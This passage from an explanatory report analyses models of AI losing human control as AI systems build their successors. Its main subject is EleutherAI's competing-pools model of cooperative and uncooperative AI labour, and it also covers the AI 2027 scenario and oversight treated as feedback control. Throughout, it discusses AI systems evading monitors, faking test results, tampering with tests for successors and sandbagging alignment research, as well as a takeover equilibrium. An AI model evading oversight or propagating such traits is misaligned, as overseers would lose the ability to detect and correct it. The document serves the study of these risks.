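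Actual safety budgets appear to be at the low end. Gan reports that safety research used about 6% of Anthropic's research computing power in one week of 2026. If AI labour were divided the same way, the limiting ratio in the equal-exponent race would be about 0.02. The comparison is rough because, as Gan notes, safety research is hard to distinguish from capability research, and some work advances both.

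More productive safety research may also encourage companies to move faster. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models companies that compete to develop AI first. When safety research becomes more productive, the companies devote more computing power to capability, which cancels 26–34% of the safety gain over the range tested. Capability research also expands under a rule that sets aside 25% of computing power for safety, from 50% to all of the remaining 75%. Risk still falls in both cases, but by less than it would if the companies kept their original pace.

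The race equations also assume that all the labour assigned to oversight is useful. If oversight received 30% of the labour and half of that achieved nothing, the limiting ratio with equal exponents would drop from 0.31 to 0.12. If the useful fraction instead fell by a fifth with every tenfold rise in capability, the effective λ_S would drop from 1.40 to about 1.26, and the ratio would go to zero even though oversight ideas were no harder to find than capability ideas.

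## Two competing pools of AI labour

The race equations allow for oversight labour that achieves nothing, but not for labour that works against oversight. EleutherAI's competing-pools model, by David Johnston, includes such labour by splitting the AI labour that builds new AI into two pools. Cooperative labour helps people monitor and correct AI systems, while uncooperative labour makes later systems harder to oversee. Each pool tends to produce more of its own kind.

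### Who belongs to which pool

EleutherAI defines uncooperative behaviour by two conditions. First, sufficiently mature audits, applied in hindsight to the same model in the same development setting, would flag it as misbehaviour. Second, it tends to instil in later systems both misbehaviour and the tendency to pass it on. An agent that fakes a test result meets the first condition, but it belongs to the uncooperative pool only if its work also makes its successors more likely to fake results and to pass on that tendency. Cooperative behaviour would pass the audits and tends to reproduce itself in the same way.

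The model classifies AI labour by task, so an AI system that misbehaves in 5% of its meaningful tasks contributes 5% of its labour to the uncooperative pool. It measures labour by its effect on progress. At parity, when AI and people contribute equally, removing the AI would halve the speed of AI development. In the central estimate, people initially contribute five times as much as AI.

Taken strictly, the definitions exclude misbehaviour that does not spread, which is most of what developers see today, and the equations have no third pool for it. EleutherAI instead counts all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating, because it expects more of it to become so, and concedes that this is crude. If only a small part of misbehaviour ever starts to spread, the uncooperative pool stays small.

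### Growth as the clock

Let A be total AI labour, and A_u and A_c its uncooperative and cooperative parts. Each part grows according to its own production, F_u or F_c, and a common speed factor Λ, which may change over time:

dA_u/dt = ΛAF_u

dA_c/dt = ΛAF_c

Write F for F_u + F_c. Total AI labour then grows at the proportional rate ΛF, and the uncooperative share, u = A_u/A, changes at the rate Λ(F_u − uF). Dividing the second rate by the first removes Λ:

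u′ = F_u/F − u

The prime means change per unit increase in the natural logarithm of A, which rises by one each time AI labour grows 2.7-fold and by 0.69 each time it doubles. The share rises when uncooperative labour makes up a larger fraction of new production than of the existing total. AI assistants derived this under Johnston's direction, and the algebra is correct.

Developers also retire old systems, so production has to replace labour as well as add to it. This multiplies the right-hand side by a turnover rate γ:

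u′ = γ(F_u/F − u)

EleutherAI sets γ at 1.75. For each unit of growth, developers produce one unit for expansion and 0.75 to replace what they retire. Faster turnover makes the share move sooner but does not change the level at which it settles.

Takeoff speed, meaning how quickly AI labour multiplies, does not affect the uncooperative share at a given ratio of AI to human labour. When AI labour reaches ten times human labour, the share is the same whether AI labour doubles every three months or every three years. Similarly, in the research race, a deployment delay postponed each level of capability without changing how far oversight lagged at that level.

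The cancellation rests on the strong assumption that everything else in the model, including the repair of known faults, speeds up along with AI labour. EleutherAI derived its fix rate from a half-life of about four months for known misbehaviour and a doubling time of five months for AI labour. If AI labour doubled every two and a half months while repairs took as long as before, the fix rate relative to growth would halve. The share of all misbehaviour with a working fix would then fall from 28% to 19%, assuming monitoring still caught half of all misbehaviour. Johnston acknowledges the general problem, noting that human pace might limit turnover and that any source of difficulty tied to calendar time would make takeoff speed matter again.

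### Who builds the next generation

Let h be human labour relative to AI labour. The model keeps the human workforce constant, so h shrinks as AI labour grows:

h′ = −h

Starting from 5, it reaches 1, which is parity, after AI labour has doubled 2.3 times.

Cooperative labour and people sometimes produce uncooperative labour by accident, through oversights or because they do not fully understand what they are training. This is leakage, and k is its rate. The original equations have separate rates for AI and for people, but the central estimate sets both to 0.062. Uncooperative labour also reproduces itself at a rate r, its self-propagation relative to cooperative labour. A value of 1, the central estimate, means that neither pool has an advantage. Before any correction, new uncooperative labour amounts to

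G = k(1 − u + h) + ru

Fixes intercept a fraction f of this flow, the fixed fraction, so that

F_u = (1 − f)G

Intercepted labour may still be useful. Retraining a model against a known fault leaves a working model that no longer has the fault, whereas a filter that blocks an output throws the work away. If δ is the part that is thrown away, cooperative production is

F_c = (1 − k)(1 − u + h) + (1 − δ)fG

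The central value of δ is 0.7, a rough judgment, but EleutherAI found that its results depended only weakly on it.

With today's central values (u = 0.05, h = 5 and f = 0.28), leakage is 0.369 and self-propagation is 0.05, so G is about 0.42. Fixes intercept 0.12 of that, leaving 0.30. Total production is 5.92, so the uncooperative pool gets 5.1% of it, almost exactly its current share. Johnston chose the leakage rate to keep that share roughly steady.

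In this calculation, 88% of new uncooperative labour is accidental, and people cause most of that accidental share. EleutherAI's *When AI builds AI, will we maintain control?*, a plain-language companion to the model, likewise describes current uncooperative behaviour as almost all leakage. As human labour declines, AI replaces people as the main source of leakage, and self-propagation accounts for a growing share of the total.

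### Monitoring and evasion

The fixed fraction depends on three stocks, each measured per unit of AI labour. One is misbehaviour that monitors have documented but nobody has fixed, b. Another is misbehaviour with a working fix, s. The third, e, is whatever keeps misbehaviour out of sight, which EleutherAI pictures as fog. They change as follows:

b′ = m(1 − u + h)/F − ρb − b

s′ = ρb − s

e′ = c₀ + vmu/F − e

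People and cooperative AI monitor with productivity m. The original allows their productivity to differ, but it is equal in the central estimate. Developers fix documented problems at a fix rate ρ of 1.27.

Evasion has a passive and an active part. The passive part, c₀, comes from the growth of AI labour, which brings new ways to fail that nobody has yet learned to look for, and an autonomous research organisation is harder to check than an assistant with a few well-defined tasks. The active part comes from uncooperative labour that works to avoid detection. The factor v is the ratio of the evasion produced by a unit of uncooperative labour to the monitoring produced by a unit of cooperative labour, and its central value is 2. It depends on effort as well as skill. If both sides were equally skilled, but uncooperative labour spent half its capacity on evasion and cooperative labour spent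 a tenth on monitoring, v would be 5.

Of the three meanings of erosion, passive evasion corresponds to lag and active evasion to interference. At today's values, interference is much smaller than lag. Active evasion adds about 0.02 to the stock of evasion per unit of growth, while passive evasion adds about 1.

The last term in each equation represents dilution. Old monitoring methods remain, but they cover a shrinking share of the growing AI workforce. Suppose all new work on monitoring stopped when monitors were catching half of misbehaviour. After AI labour doubled, they would catch only a third, even if no AI system tried to hide.

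The observed fraction is (b + s)/(b + s + e), and the fixed fraction is s/(b + s + e). When the stocks are in balance, fixed problems make up ρ/(1 + ρ) of documented ones, or 56%. If the observed fraction is 50%, the fixed fraction is therefore 28%. Only the fixed fraction holds back uncooperative labour, because knowing about a problem has no effect in these equations until the problem is fixed.

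### What the loop adds

The published equations make it possible to switch the feedback off and see how much difference it makes. Suppose that AI labour has grown so much that human labour no longer matters, and hold the fixed fraction at today's 28%. The uncooperative share stops changing when u = F_u/F, which with central values means

0.72(0.062 + 0.938u) = u[1 − 0.196(0.062 + 0.938u)]

The solutions are about 0.16 and 1.54. A share cannot exceed 1, so the pool settles at 16%. Leakage that gets past the fixes is 0.72 × 0.062, or 4.5% of production. Each unit of it leaves 0.72 of a unit in the next round, 0.52 in the one after, and so on, which adds up to 3.6 units including the original. Multiplying 4.5% by 3.6 gives roughly the same 16%.

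Now let the fixed fraction respond. In the long run the observed fraction is

(1 − u) / [(1 − u) + 1.01F + 2u]

where the denominator adds up monitoring, passive evasion and active evasion. A larger uncooperative share lowers this fraction, which lowers the fixed fraction, which in turn raises the share. The two come to rest together at a share of 25%.

| | Today | Long run, fixed fraction held at 28% | Long run, fixed fraction erodes |
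|---|---|---|---|
| Uncooperative share | 5% | 16% | 25% |
| Observed fraction | 50% | 50% | 34% |
| Fixed fraction | 28% | 28% | 19% |
| Accidental part of new uncooperative labour | 88% | 25% | 15% |

The feedback loop therefore accounts for nearly ten percentage points of the long-run share. The rest of the increase from 5% would occur even if oversight did not weaken, because self-propagation matters more once people no longer do most of the building.

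The loop has two channels, and each is fairly weak alone. The share would settle at about 18% if the only damage came from having fewer cooperative monitors, and at about 19% if monitoring stayed at full strength and the only damage came from uncooperative labour actively working on evasion. Together, the channels bring the share to 25%, an increase greater than the sum of their separate effects, because each enlarges the pool that drives the other.

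At central values the loop makes the problem worse, but uncooperative labour that starts with a small share does not take over. The equations have a second stable state, in which all AI labour is uncooperative and nobody is left to monitor it, but the uncooperative share reaches that state only from above about 93%. Below that level the share tends towards 25%, though the pull is very weak across most of the range. At a share of 60%, for instance, uncooperative labour still captures 59.3% of new production, so the share falls by only about one percentage point while AI labour grows 2.7-fold. Because the pull is so weak, a small change in the parameters can remove the stable state at 25%.

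### Two one-way flows

The equations are the same for both pools except in two respects. First, labour leaks only from the cooperative pool to the uncooperative one. EleutherAI's reason is that subverting oversight is often useful for other goals, so systems learn to do it when developers neglect the problem, whereas a careless mistake is unlikely to make a system more cooperative. Second, people and cooperative AI suppress uncooperative labour by correcting it, but nothing suppresses cooperative labour. The argument is that systems which have drifted into misbehaviour need not work together. Johnston accepts that they might if the uncooperative pool grew to rival the cooperative one, but left this possibility out of the model.

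Leakage keeps the uncooperative share from falling to zero while k is positive, whereas in the earlier toy model of misbehaving systems, a share below the tipping level dies out.

The assumption that uncooperative labour never produces cooperative labour has a surprisingly large effect. Suppose that uncooperative labour also failed to pass on its traits 6.2% of the time, and produced cooperative labour instead. Its long-run share would then be 17% rather than 25%. Complete takeover would no longer be an equilibrium, because even a wholly uncooperative workforce would keep producing some cooperative successors. Such failures may not be rare. A system with an unusual hidden aim might struggle to reproduce that aim exactly, for the same reasons that developers struggle to instil theirs. But a failed attempt could just as well produce a system that is uncooperative in some other way, which would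 support the original assumption.

One-way suppression, by contrast, makes the model more optimistic, because under it uncooperative labour can hide from monitors but cannot disable them or retrain the systems that run them. Such a model can only partly represent Pistillo and colleagues' "misalignment cycle", in which a misaligned agent tampers with the tests for its successor. Tampering that conceals the successor's behaviour counts as evasion, but the model cannot represent tampering that makes developers discard a well-behaved successor.

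### When self-propagation alone is enough

Without leakage, a pool can persist only by reproducing itself. Set k to zero, and suppose that human labour no longer matters and the uncooperative share is very small. Total production is then close to 1, and the share equation becomes

u′ = γ[(1 − f)r − 1]u

The pool grows if (1 − f)r is greater than 1, which means that

r > 1/(1 − f)

With a fixed fraction of 28%, the threshold is about 1.39, so uncooperative labour would have to reproduce itself 39% more effectively than cooperative labour to spread from a small start. (At one point in the post, the text has r − f in place of (1 − f)r. The two agree when r is 1, but r − f would put the threshold at 1.28. The collected equations use the product.)

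Human labour raises the threshold, because people produce cooperative systems in proportion to their own numbers, however few cooperative AI systems there are. The condition for the trait to spread becomes r > (1 + h)/(1 − f). If people contribute five times as much labour as AI, the self-propagation rate r would have to exceed 8.3. The threshold falls to 2.8 when they contribute equally, and approaches 1.39 as human labour becomes negligible relative to AI labour. A trait that dies out under today's conditions could therefore spread later, as AI does more of the work, even if its r stays the same.

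Epidemiologists use a threshold of the same form. The basic reproduction number, R₀, is the average number of people whom one infected person infects when everyone is susceptible, and an outbreak can grow if R₀ is greater than 1. According to *Commentary on the use of the reproduction number R* (Vegvari, Abbott and colleagues, 2021), vaccinating a fraction 1 − 1/R₀ of people at random is enough to prevent an epidemic in simple models. That is half the population if R₀ is 2, and 67% if it is 3, which is roughly the value for COVID-19. In Johnston's model, r takes the place of R₀, and fixes take the place of vaccinations. If uncooperative labour reproduced itself twice as well as cooperative labour, developers would need working fixes for half of all misbehaviour to contain it, well above the current estimate of 28%.

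At the central value of r = 1, the effective reproduction number, (1 − f)r, is 0.72. Because this is below 1, self-propagation alone could not sustain the uncooperative pool. The pool persists because leakage keeps restarting it. Some animal diseases, such as monkeypox and H5N1 bird flu, behave similarly in people. *Inference of R0 and Transmission Heterogeneity* describes their "stuttering chains" of infection, in which the disease enters from outside, passes between a few people and dies out. Preventing introductions reduces the number of cases in proportion, and preventing leakage would reduce the uncooperative pool in the same way, at least while the pool is small.

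Uncooperative labour differs from an epidemic in a worrying way, because its effective reproduction number rises as it spreads and the fixed fraction falls, whereas an epidemic's falls as people become immune. At the long-run share of 25%, the number is 0.81 instead of 0.72, and the threshold for r has dropped from 1.39 to 1.23. In an epidemic, an effective reproduction number of 1 also means a constant number of new infections, but in the model it means a constant share of AI labour, so the amount of uncooperative labour still doubles whenever the total does.

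Vegvari and colleagues stress that R₀ depends on how people live and behave as well as on the pathogen. Similarly, r would depend on developers' practices, such as how they reuse old training data and how much they let AI systems shape their successors. A value of r measured in one laboratory set-up may therefore not hold in another.

### Constant rates and a single pool

EleutherAI lists many limitations, of which the most serious may be that leakage, self-propagation and the fix rate stay constant while AI labour grows thousands of times over. Leakage would rise if more capable systems pursued broader goals that conflict more often with their developers' wishes. The fix rate could rise if developers learn to write fixes that generalise, or fall if they meet faults that are harder to fix.

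Self-propagation would probably change even if no AI system became better at it. The uncooperative pool must contain some traits that spread well and others that barely spread, and those that spread well will make up a growing share of the pool. Johnston points this out and suggests splitting each pool into five according to how strongly its members reproduce their tendencies. But each new pool would need its own rates, and there are hardly any data for estimating them.

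Averages can mislead epidemiologists in the same way. *The R = 1 threshold can misclassify epidemic stability* (Parag, Santillana and colleagues, 2026) shows that the reproduction number for a whole population can be 1 while infections grow exponentially in some groups. For example, two groups of equal weight with reproduction numbers of 1.5 and 0.5 would give an overall value of 1.

The effect on the competing pools can be large. Suppose uncooperative labour makes up 1% of the total, with no leakage and a fixed fraction of 28%. Half of it has a self-propagation of 1.6 and half of 0.4, so the average is 1, well below the threshold. The share first falls to 0.8% after about one and a half doublings of AI labour, which would look like successful containment. But the half at 1.6 is above the threshold, and after 3.6 doublings the share is back at 1% and rising. A single pool with a constant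 self-propagation of 1 would by then have shrunk to 0.3%.

*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (2026) models selection among many types of AI. In this model, once people no longer penalise misaligned systems by declining to deploy them, the fastest-growing type eventually prevails, whatever mixture people established before. If that type is fully self-directed, alignment disappears in the long run. People can prevent this by continuing to give aligned systems benefits that other systems do not get, such as restoring them after a shock. In Johnston's terms, they would have to keep suppressing r through incentives as well as detection.

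Rates can also fluctuate. For example, someone might discover a new way for traits to spread, which works until developers block it. EleutherAI argues that these fluctuations raise the overall risk, because an unusually good period adds little safety while an unusually bad one may do permanent damage.

The companion piece partly defends stable rates by arguing that a deceptive system can distort what monitors record much more easily than it can alter the underlying rates of leakage and propagation. This is plausible for deception, but selection changes the average rate even without deception.

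### Errors and overload

The model assumes that suppression stops only uncooperative tasks. Its observed fraction is the share of misbehaviour that monitors catch, and it has no term for false alarms. Suppose that monitors catch half of uncooperative tasks and wrongly flag 5% of cooperative ones. If 5% of tasks are uncooperative, monitors flag 2.5% of all tasks correctly and 4.75% by mistake, so almost two thirds of the tasks they stop are harmless. The equations leave out this lost work, and Johnston accepts that they are a poor guide to the drawbacks of stricter control.

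They also assume that developers can fix a problem only after observing it. Developers can limit some harm without first detecting a problem, for instance by restricting what an AI agent can access. Leaving this out makes the model somewhat too pessimistic.

The equations are least reliable when the uncooperative share is large. A large uncooperative pool might attack cooperative labour or try to capture it, instead of merely hiding, and developers might run out of capacity to correct it. The model rules out the kind of overload that Rudolph and Repenning describe, because developers fix the same proportion of documented problems however many there are. On the other hand, people who saw widespread misbehaviour might move resources from building AI to making it safe, which the model excludes by holding policy constant.

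EleutherAI treats any share above 10% as high-risk and considers the model less informative there, although it calls the exact threshold somewhat arbitrary. Both long-run results, 16% and 25%, are above that threshold, and the tipping level, near 93%, is far above it. The equations are therefore more reliable for describing how a share of 5% begins to rise than for predicting where it would stop.

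## What the competing-pools model predicts

EleutherAI runs the competing-pools equations forward from today's central values and checks whether the uncooperative share stays below its 10% high-risk line.

### The central path

The uncooperative share starts at 5%. At the central rate of 2.4 doublings a year, AI labour equals human labour after about a year. The share passes 10% roughly 1.4 years later, when AI labour is about ten times human labour. It then rises more slowly, passing 20% only when AI labour is thousands of times human labour, and settles near 25%.

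The dates depend on how fast AI labour doubles, and EleutherAI considers a doubling time of three to seven months plausible. The share would pass 10% about ten months after parity if AI labour doubles every three months, and almost two years after parity if it doubles every seven.

Nothing changes abruptly at parity or anywhere else on this path. EleutherAI concludes that no single handoff from people to AI decides who stays in control, so it isn't enough for developers to aim to be well prepared for one. The change is gradual partly because the parameters are constant, and a sudden jump in leakage would cause a sudden failure.

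### Sampled futures

Because the central values are uncertain, EleutherAI also draws many combinations of values at random and runs the model for each, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation. It varies seven parameters:

| Parameter | Central value | Sampled range |
|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 0.062 | 0.006–0.22 in 82% of draws, 0.22–0.95 in the rest |
| Leakage from people | 0.062 | 0.045–0.085 |
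| Self-propagation | 1 | 0.85–1.35 |
| Evasion relative to monitoring | 2 | 0.73–5.48 |
| Observed fraction today | 50% | 30–90% |
| Observed fraction in the long run, if nearly all AI labour is cooperative | 50% | 5–95% |
| AI's skill at monitoring relative to people's | 1 | 1/3–3 |

The high range for AI leakage represents worlds in which alignment is very hard. EleutherAI discards combinations in which the observed fraction would now be changing by more than ten percentage points a year. The fix rate and the remaining parameters stay at their central values.

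In 35% of the sampled worlds, the uncooperative share ends below 10%. Most of the serious failures happen faster than the central path. Among worlds where the share ends above 20%, half cross that level by the time AI labour is about ten times human labour, and the fastest quarter cross it within about five months of parity. The slowest quarter don't cross it until AI labour exceeds 200 times human labour.

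The 35% depends heavily on the ranges, which are judgments. Self-propagation is drawn uniformly from 0.85 to 1.35, so before any draws are discarded, 70% of them give uncooperative labour an advantage, although the central estimate gives it none. A range centred on 1 would leave more worlds below the line.

The test is also strict, because a world would count as high-risk even if the share rose above 10% only after an impossible amount of growth. To find where the share settles, EleutherAI follows each world until AI labour has grown by a factor of about 10⁹⁵, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

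### Single changes that rescue the central path

Changing any one of four parameters can bring the long-run share below 10%. The third column below gives EleutherAI's thresholds. The last column, calculated from the published equations, shows how far each parameter would have to move in the opposite direction before the share no longer settled at any level short of complete takeover.

| Parameter | Central value | Share settles below 10% | Share rises to 100% |
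|---|---|---|---|
| Leakage from cooperative AI | 0.062 | below about 0.03 | above about 0.08 |
| Self-propagation | 1 | below about 0.7 | above about 1.04 |
| Monitoring, relative to today's effort | 1 | above about 3 | below about 0.75 |
| Fix rate | 1.27 | above about 7.6 | below about 0.8 |

Leakage could be half the central estimate because the data are poor, or because AI developers prove more reliable than human ones. It could be much lower than that, because the central estimate counts all observed misbehaviour as self-propagating. If only a tenth of misbehaviour spreads, the uncooperative share ends up at about 1.5%.

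EleutherAI sees no strong reason to expect self-propagation as low as 0.7. The model already includes developers' efforts to suppress uncooperative labour as fixes, so the disadvantage would need another cause.

Tripling monitoring has the same effect whether developers put in three times the effort or monitoring proves three times easier than expected. Either way, monitoring has to improve against both passive and active evasion, because stopping only active evasion would still leave the share at about 18%.

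Faster fixing has sharply diminishing returns:

| Fix rate, relative to central value | Documented problems with a working fix | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 56% | 25% |
| 2 | 72% | 15% |
| 3 | 79% | 13% |
| 6 | 88% | 10% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 8% |

Developers can fix only what monitors have found, so even if they fixed every documented problem immediately, the roughly 55% of misbehaviour that monitors miss would pass into the next generation. Similarly, if monitors caught everything but the fix rate stayed at 1.27, 44% of documented problems would still lack a fix, and the share would settle at about 5%.

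Monitoring and fixing therefore work better together. Doubling both lowers the share to about 8%, further than either tripling monitoring or fixing six times as fast would alone. The model does not include the cost of either, so it cannot show which mix is cheapest.

On the central path, the uncooperative share would still end near 25% if developers started with a smaller share, made fewer mistakes themselves or became better at monitoring. When AI labour is a hundred times human labour, people contribute about 1% of the total, so their error rate and their skill at monitoring hardly matter. The starting share stops mattering because every share below about 93% tends towards the same level.

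This result depends on treating leakage from people and leakage from AI as independent. But careful human developers might build careful AI developers, in which case better human practice would also lower AI leakage and so change the outcome.

### How close the central path is to takeover

The long-run share responds very unevenly to self-propagation. Holding everything else at its central value, the published equations give:

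| Self-propagation | Long-run uncooperative share |
|---|---|
| 0.7 | 10% |
| 0.8 | 12% |
| 0.9 | 16% |
| 1.0 | 25% |
| 1.03 | 35% |
| 1.04 or more | 100% |

A 4% change in this parameter, far smaller than the uncertainty about it, thus separates a large minority from complete takeover. Close to the threshold, however, the share rises extremely slowly. With self-propagation at 1.05, the share is only about three percentage points higher than on the central path when AI labour reaches a thousand times human labour, and it does not pass 50% until AI labour has grown by a factor of more than a billion billion. The fixed parameters would have become unrealistic well before then, so the two paths are both bad and, for practical purposes, nearly the same.

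The same unevenness explains why fluctuations in self-propagation do harm even when they average out. If self-propagation spends equal time at 0.9 and 1.1, the share moves towards 16% during the low periods and towards 100% during the high ones. Brief swings largely cancel because the share moves slowly, but long or very large ones do not.

EleutherAI tested this by letting both self-propagation and leakage vary over time in the sampled worlds. "Heavy-tailed" variation includes occasional extreme swings.

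| Size of fluctuations | Worlds staying below 10%, light-tailed | Worlds staying below 10%, heavy-tailed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35% | 35% |
| Moderate (20%) | 29% | 25% |
| High (40%) | 27% | 20% |

Some of this drop may come from worlds that cross the 10% line briefly and recover. The analysis probably understates the danger in another respect, because the model doesn't include events in which a large uncooperative pool permanently seizes control. EleutherAI therefore counts crossings of the line instead of takeovers.

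### The *AI 2027* scenario

EleutherAI also uses the model to represent a well-known story of how people might lose control of AI. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that uses each generation of AI to build the next. Its Agent-3 is "misaligned but not adversarially so". It tries to make Agent-4 follow the company's written rules, but cannot reliably tell whether it has succeeded. Agent-4 knowingly works against the company by underperforming on alignment research that might expose it and planning to align its successor to itself.

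In the competing-pools model, Agent-3's failure corresponds to leakage and Agent-4's plan to self-propagation. EleutherAI models Agent-4's arrival as a jump in leakage to 0.9, so that nine tenths of the effort cooperative AI puts into reproducing itself produces uncooperative labour instead. In this run, the uncooperative share is about 25% when AI labour is ten times human labour, and close to 100% when it is a hundred times as large.

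The model keeps leakage constant everywhere else. EleutherAI thinks that leakage changes too little in its own model and too much in the scenario. But the scenario may be less abrupt than this mapping suggests. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote it, says in episode *50* of the podcast AXRP (2026) that the systems become "more coherently misaligned" over time. *AI 2027* likewise has Agent-4's goals evolve gradually during training. The speed of the change matters for detection because newly uncooperative labour needs time to develop ways of hiding. A sudden jump would therefore show up as a rise in observed misbehaviour, whereas a slow climb to the same level might not.

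In the scenario's more hopeful ending, OpenBrain slows down, returns to a design whose reasoning people can read, and moves much of its computing power to safety. EleutherAI calculated that if leakage stayed at 0.9, both the fix rate and monitoring productivity would have to increase thirtyfold to hold the uncooperative share just above 10%.

Containment on these terms would waste about 60% of everything that AI development produced. Fixes would have to intercept about 95% of new uncooperative labour, and at the central value developers lose 70% of the labour they intercept.

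EleutherAI warns that its results would differ sharply if leakage were 0.8 or 0.99, and that the scenario does not clearly support any of these values. The long-run equations are less sensitive to leakage than this warning implies. Holding the share at exactly 10% requires an increase of about 26-fold at a leakage of 0.8, 33-fold at 0.9 and 41-fold at 0.99.

The thirtyfold figure roughly matches what OpenBrain does in the scenario. EleutherAI estimates that the company slows AI progress tenfold and increases safety investment tenfold. The slowdown gives overseers ten times as long for each doubling of AI labour. If the output of safety research grows with the square root of investment, the extra investment multiplies that output by about 3.2, and the combined effect is a factor of about 32. EleutherAI calls the agreement surprising because it could only infer these numbers loosely from the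 scenario's prose.

The agreement is not evidence that a slowdown like OpenBrain's would succeed. Lifland told AXRP that the team tried to write a good ending that did not depend on solving alignment within two or three months, but found none that seemed realistic. In the ending they published, the developers' solution happens to work, though they cannot be confident that it does.

### From results to policy

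Taking the model at face value, EleutherAI suggests roughly tripling investment in safety. That would produce the threefold increase in monitoring that rescues the central path only if monitoring grows in proportion to investment. If it grows with the square root of investment, as in the *AI 2027* comparison, developers would need nine times the investment. Gan reports that Anthropic devotes 6% of its research computing power to safety. Tripling that share would bring it to 18%, and multiplying it by nine would bring it to 54%.

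In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, proposed a more drastic course: delaying superintelligence until 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries (Axios, *First look*, 2026). In the competing-pools model, a slowdown lowers the long-run share only if monitoring or repair slows less than the growth of AI labour. If engineers kept fixing known problems at today's pace while AI labour doubled every 30 months instead of every five months, the fix rate relative to growth would be six times as high. That would bring the long-run share down to about 10%.

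EleutherAI is more confident in a second recommendation, which depends less on particular parameter values. Companies and governments should build the capacity to change course quickly and forcefully when signs of rising risk appear.

Johnston puts little weight on the model's outputs as predictions. They are very sensitive to leakage and self-propagation, and the evidence on both is poor. Johnston sees reasons to expect misbehaviour to propagate itself more in future, but no clear indication of how much more.

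The model has received little outside comment. One early reader asked whether it should allow for harmful cooperation, such as collusion between AI systems, and for helpful non-cooperation, such as misaligned systems ignoring one another. Harmful cooperation is largely a matter of definition, since "cooperative" in the model means cooperative with human oversight. Helpful non-cooperation could change the forecast, because uncooperative systems that did not help one another might also be worse at reproducing their traits.

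A more basic objection is that loss of control is too complicated to model at all. EleutherAI replies in its companion piece that simple models have worked for other complex systems, citing epidemic curves and bank stress tests. But epidemiologists can check their curves against many past outbreaks. There is no comparable record for checking this model, because nobody has yet observed a self-propagating uncooperative pool grow through several generations of AI.

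## Oversight as feedback control

EleutherAI's forecasts hold developers' effort constant while the uncooperative share rises, but developers would respond to what they measured. Control theory, the branch of engineering behind thermostats and autopilots, studies when such responses bring a system back to its target and when they make it swing further away.

### The parts of the loop

In a heated room with a thermostat, the room is the system being controlled, which engineers call the plant. The thermometer is the sensor, the rule for switching the heating on is the controller, and the boiler is the actuator, which applies the correction.

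In AI development, the plant is the series of AI systems a company trains and runs. Monitors, audits and tests are the sensors. The controller is whatever turns their findings into decisions, such as a safety team, a written rule or another AI system. The actuators include retraining, limits on what an agent can access, and shutdown. Training on people's ratings is already a closed loop of this kind, according to the survey *When control meets large language models* (2026).

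Barrett, Bruvere and colleagues (2025), in *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, apply a method from safety engineering that treats accidents as failures to keep a system within set limits. They point out that an AI can be either the controlled system or the controller, and that a loop can fail even when every component works as intended. Their framework covers only a simple loop and does not yet extend to groups of agents, self-improving systems or loops without a single controller, all of which matter when AI agents build AI.

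Four properties largely determine how well a loop works. Gain is how strongly the controller responds to a given error. Delay is the time between a change in the plant and the controller's correction. Observability is whether the sensor readings are enough to work out the plant's internal state. The stability margin is how far a quantity such as the gain can change before the system stops returning to its target.

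### How delay limits correction

Let x be the amount by which misbehaviour exceeds the level a company tolerates. Without correction, this excess grows by a fraction g with each release. Developers remove K times the excess they last measured, so K is the gain. If the measurement is up to date, then

x(n+1) = (1 + g)x(n) − Kx(n) = (1 + g − K)x(n)

The excess dies out if the multiplier is between −1 and 1, so K must be between g and 2 + g. If K is below g, growth outpaces correction. If K is above 1 + g, developers overshoot and restrict their systems more than they intended, so x becomes negative and they loosen the restrictions under the rule. If K is above 2 + g, each overshoot is larger than the last.

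Now suppose that measurements are one release old:

x(n+1) = (1 + g)x(n) − Kx(n−1)

Solutions of the form x(n) = zⁿ satisfy z² − (1 + g)z + K = 0, and the excess dies out only if both roots are smaller than 1 in size. The product of the roots is K, so K must be below 1, and it must still exceed g. The stable range for K has shrunk from between g and 2 + g to between g and 1. If misbehaviour doubles with each release, g is 1 and no gain can control it. With K = 1, for example, an excess of 10 grows to 20, 30 and 40.

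The table shows an excess of 10 that appears suddenly, with g = 0.2.

| Release | K = 1.1, no delay | K = 0.36, one release of delay | K = 1.1, one release of delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 10.0 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 12.0 | 12.0 |
| 2 | 0.1 | 10.8 | 3.4 |
| 3 | 0.0 | 8.6 | −9.1 |
| 4 | 0.0 | 6.5 | −14.7 |
| 5 | 0.0 | 4.7 | −7.6 |
| 6 | 0.0 | 3.3 | 7.0 |
| 7 | 0.0 | 2.2 | 16.8 |

A strong response works almost at once when measurements are current, but when they are old it produces growing swings, because developers keep correcting a problem that has since changed.

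Faster growth also narrows the range of gains that keep the system stable. At g = 0.2, a gain of 0.36 could fall by 44% or nearly triple before control failed. At g = 0.8, the stable range runs only from 0.8 to 1, so even a gain of 0.9, the midpoint, can rise or fall by only about 11%. Longer delays lower the maximum growth rate that oversight can control. With a delay of d releases, a stabilizing gain exists only if g is less than 1/d, which is 50% for two releases and 33% for three. Releasing smaller updates more often therefore brings little benefit if audits and repairs take as many months as before.

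The equation makes misbehaviour look harder to control in one respect, because it allows negative values and actual misbehaviour cannot fall below zero. A large enough correction could therefore eliminate misbehaviour whatever the delay, but leakage from the cooperative pool would cause it to return.

When feedback only reinforces growth, as in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026), delay instead determines how soon one can tell which regime the system is in.

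### What the sensors miss

Incomplete monitoring lowers the effective gain. If monitors catch half of the excess and developers remove K times that amount, the effective gain is K/2. With g = 0.2 and K = 0.5, the effective gain is 0.25, which is just enough for control. In the competing-pools model, the observed fraction eventually falls from 50% to 34%. The same fall in this model would lower the effective gain to 0.17, and the excess would start to grow.

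Developers who knew how much they were missing could compensate with a higher K, but no value of K can correct a type of misbehaviour that leaves no trace in any reading. If such a type grew by 20% per release, it would be 38 times as large after 20 releases, even if developers controlled all visible misbehaviour perfectly. Feedback control therefore works only if any hidden misbehaviour shrinks or stays small without correction.

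### Proofs and vocabularies

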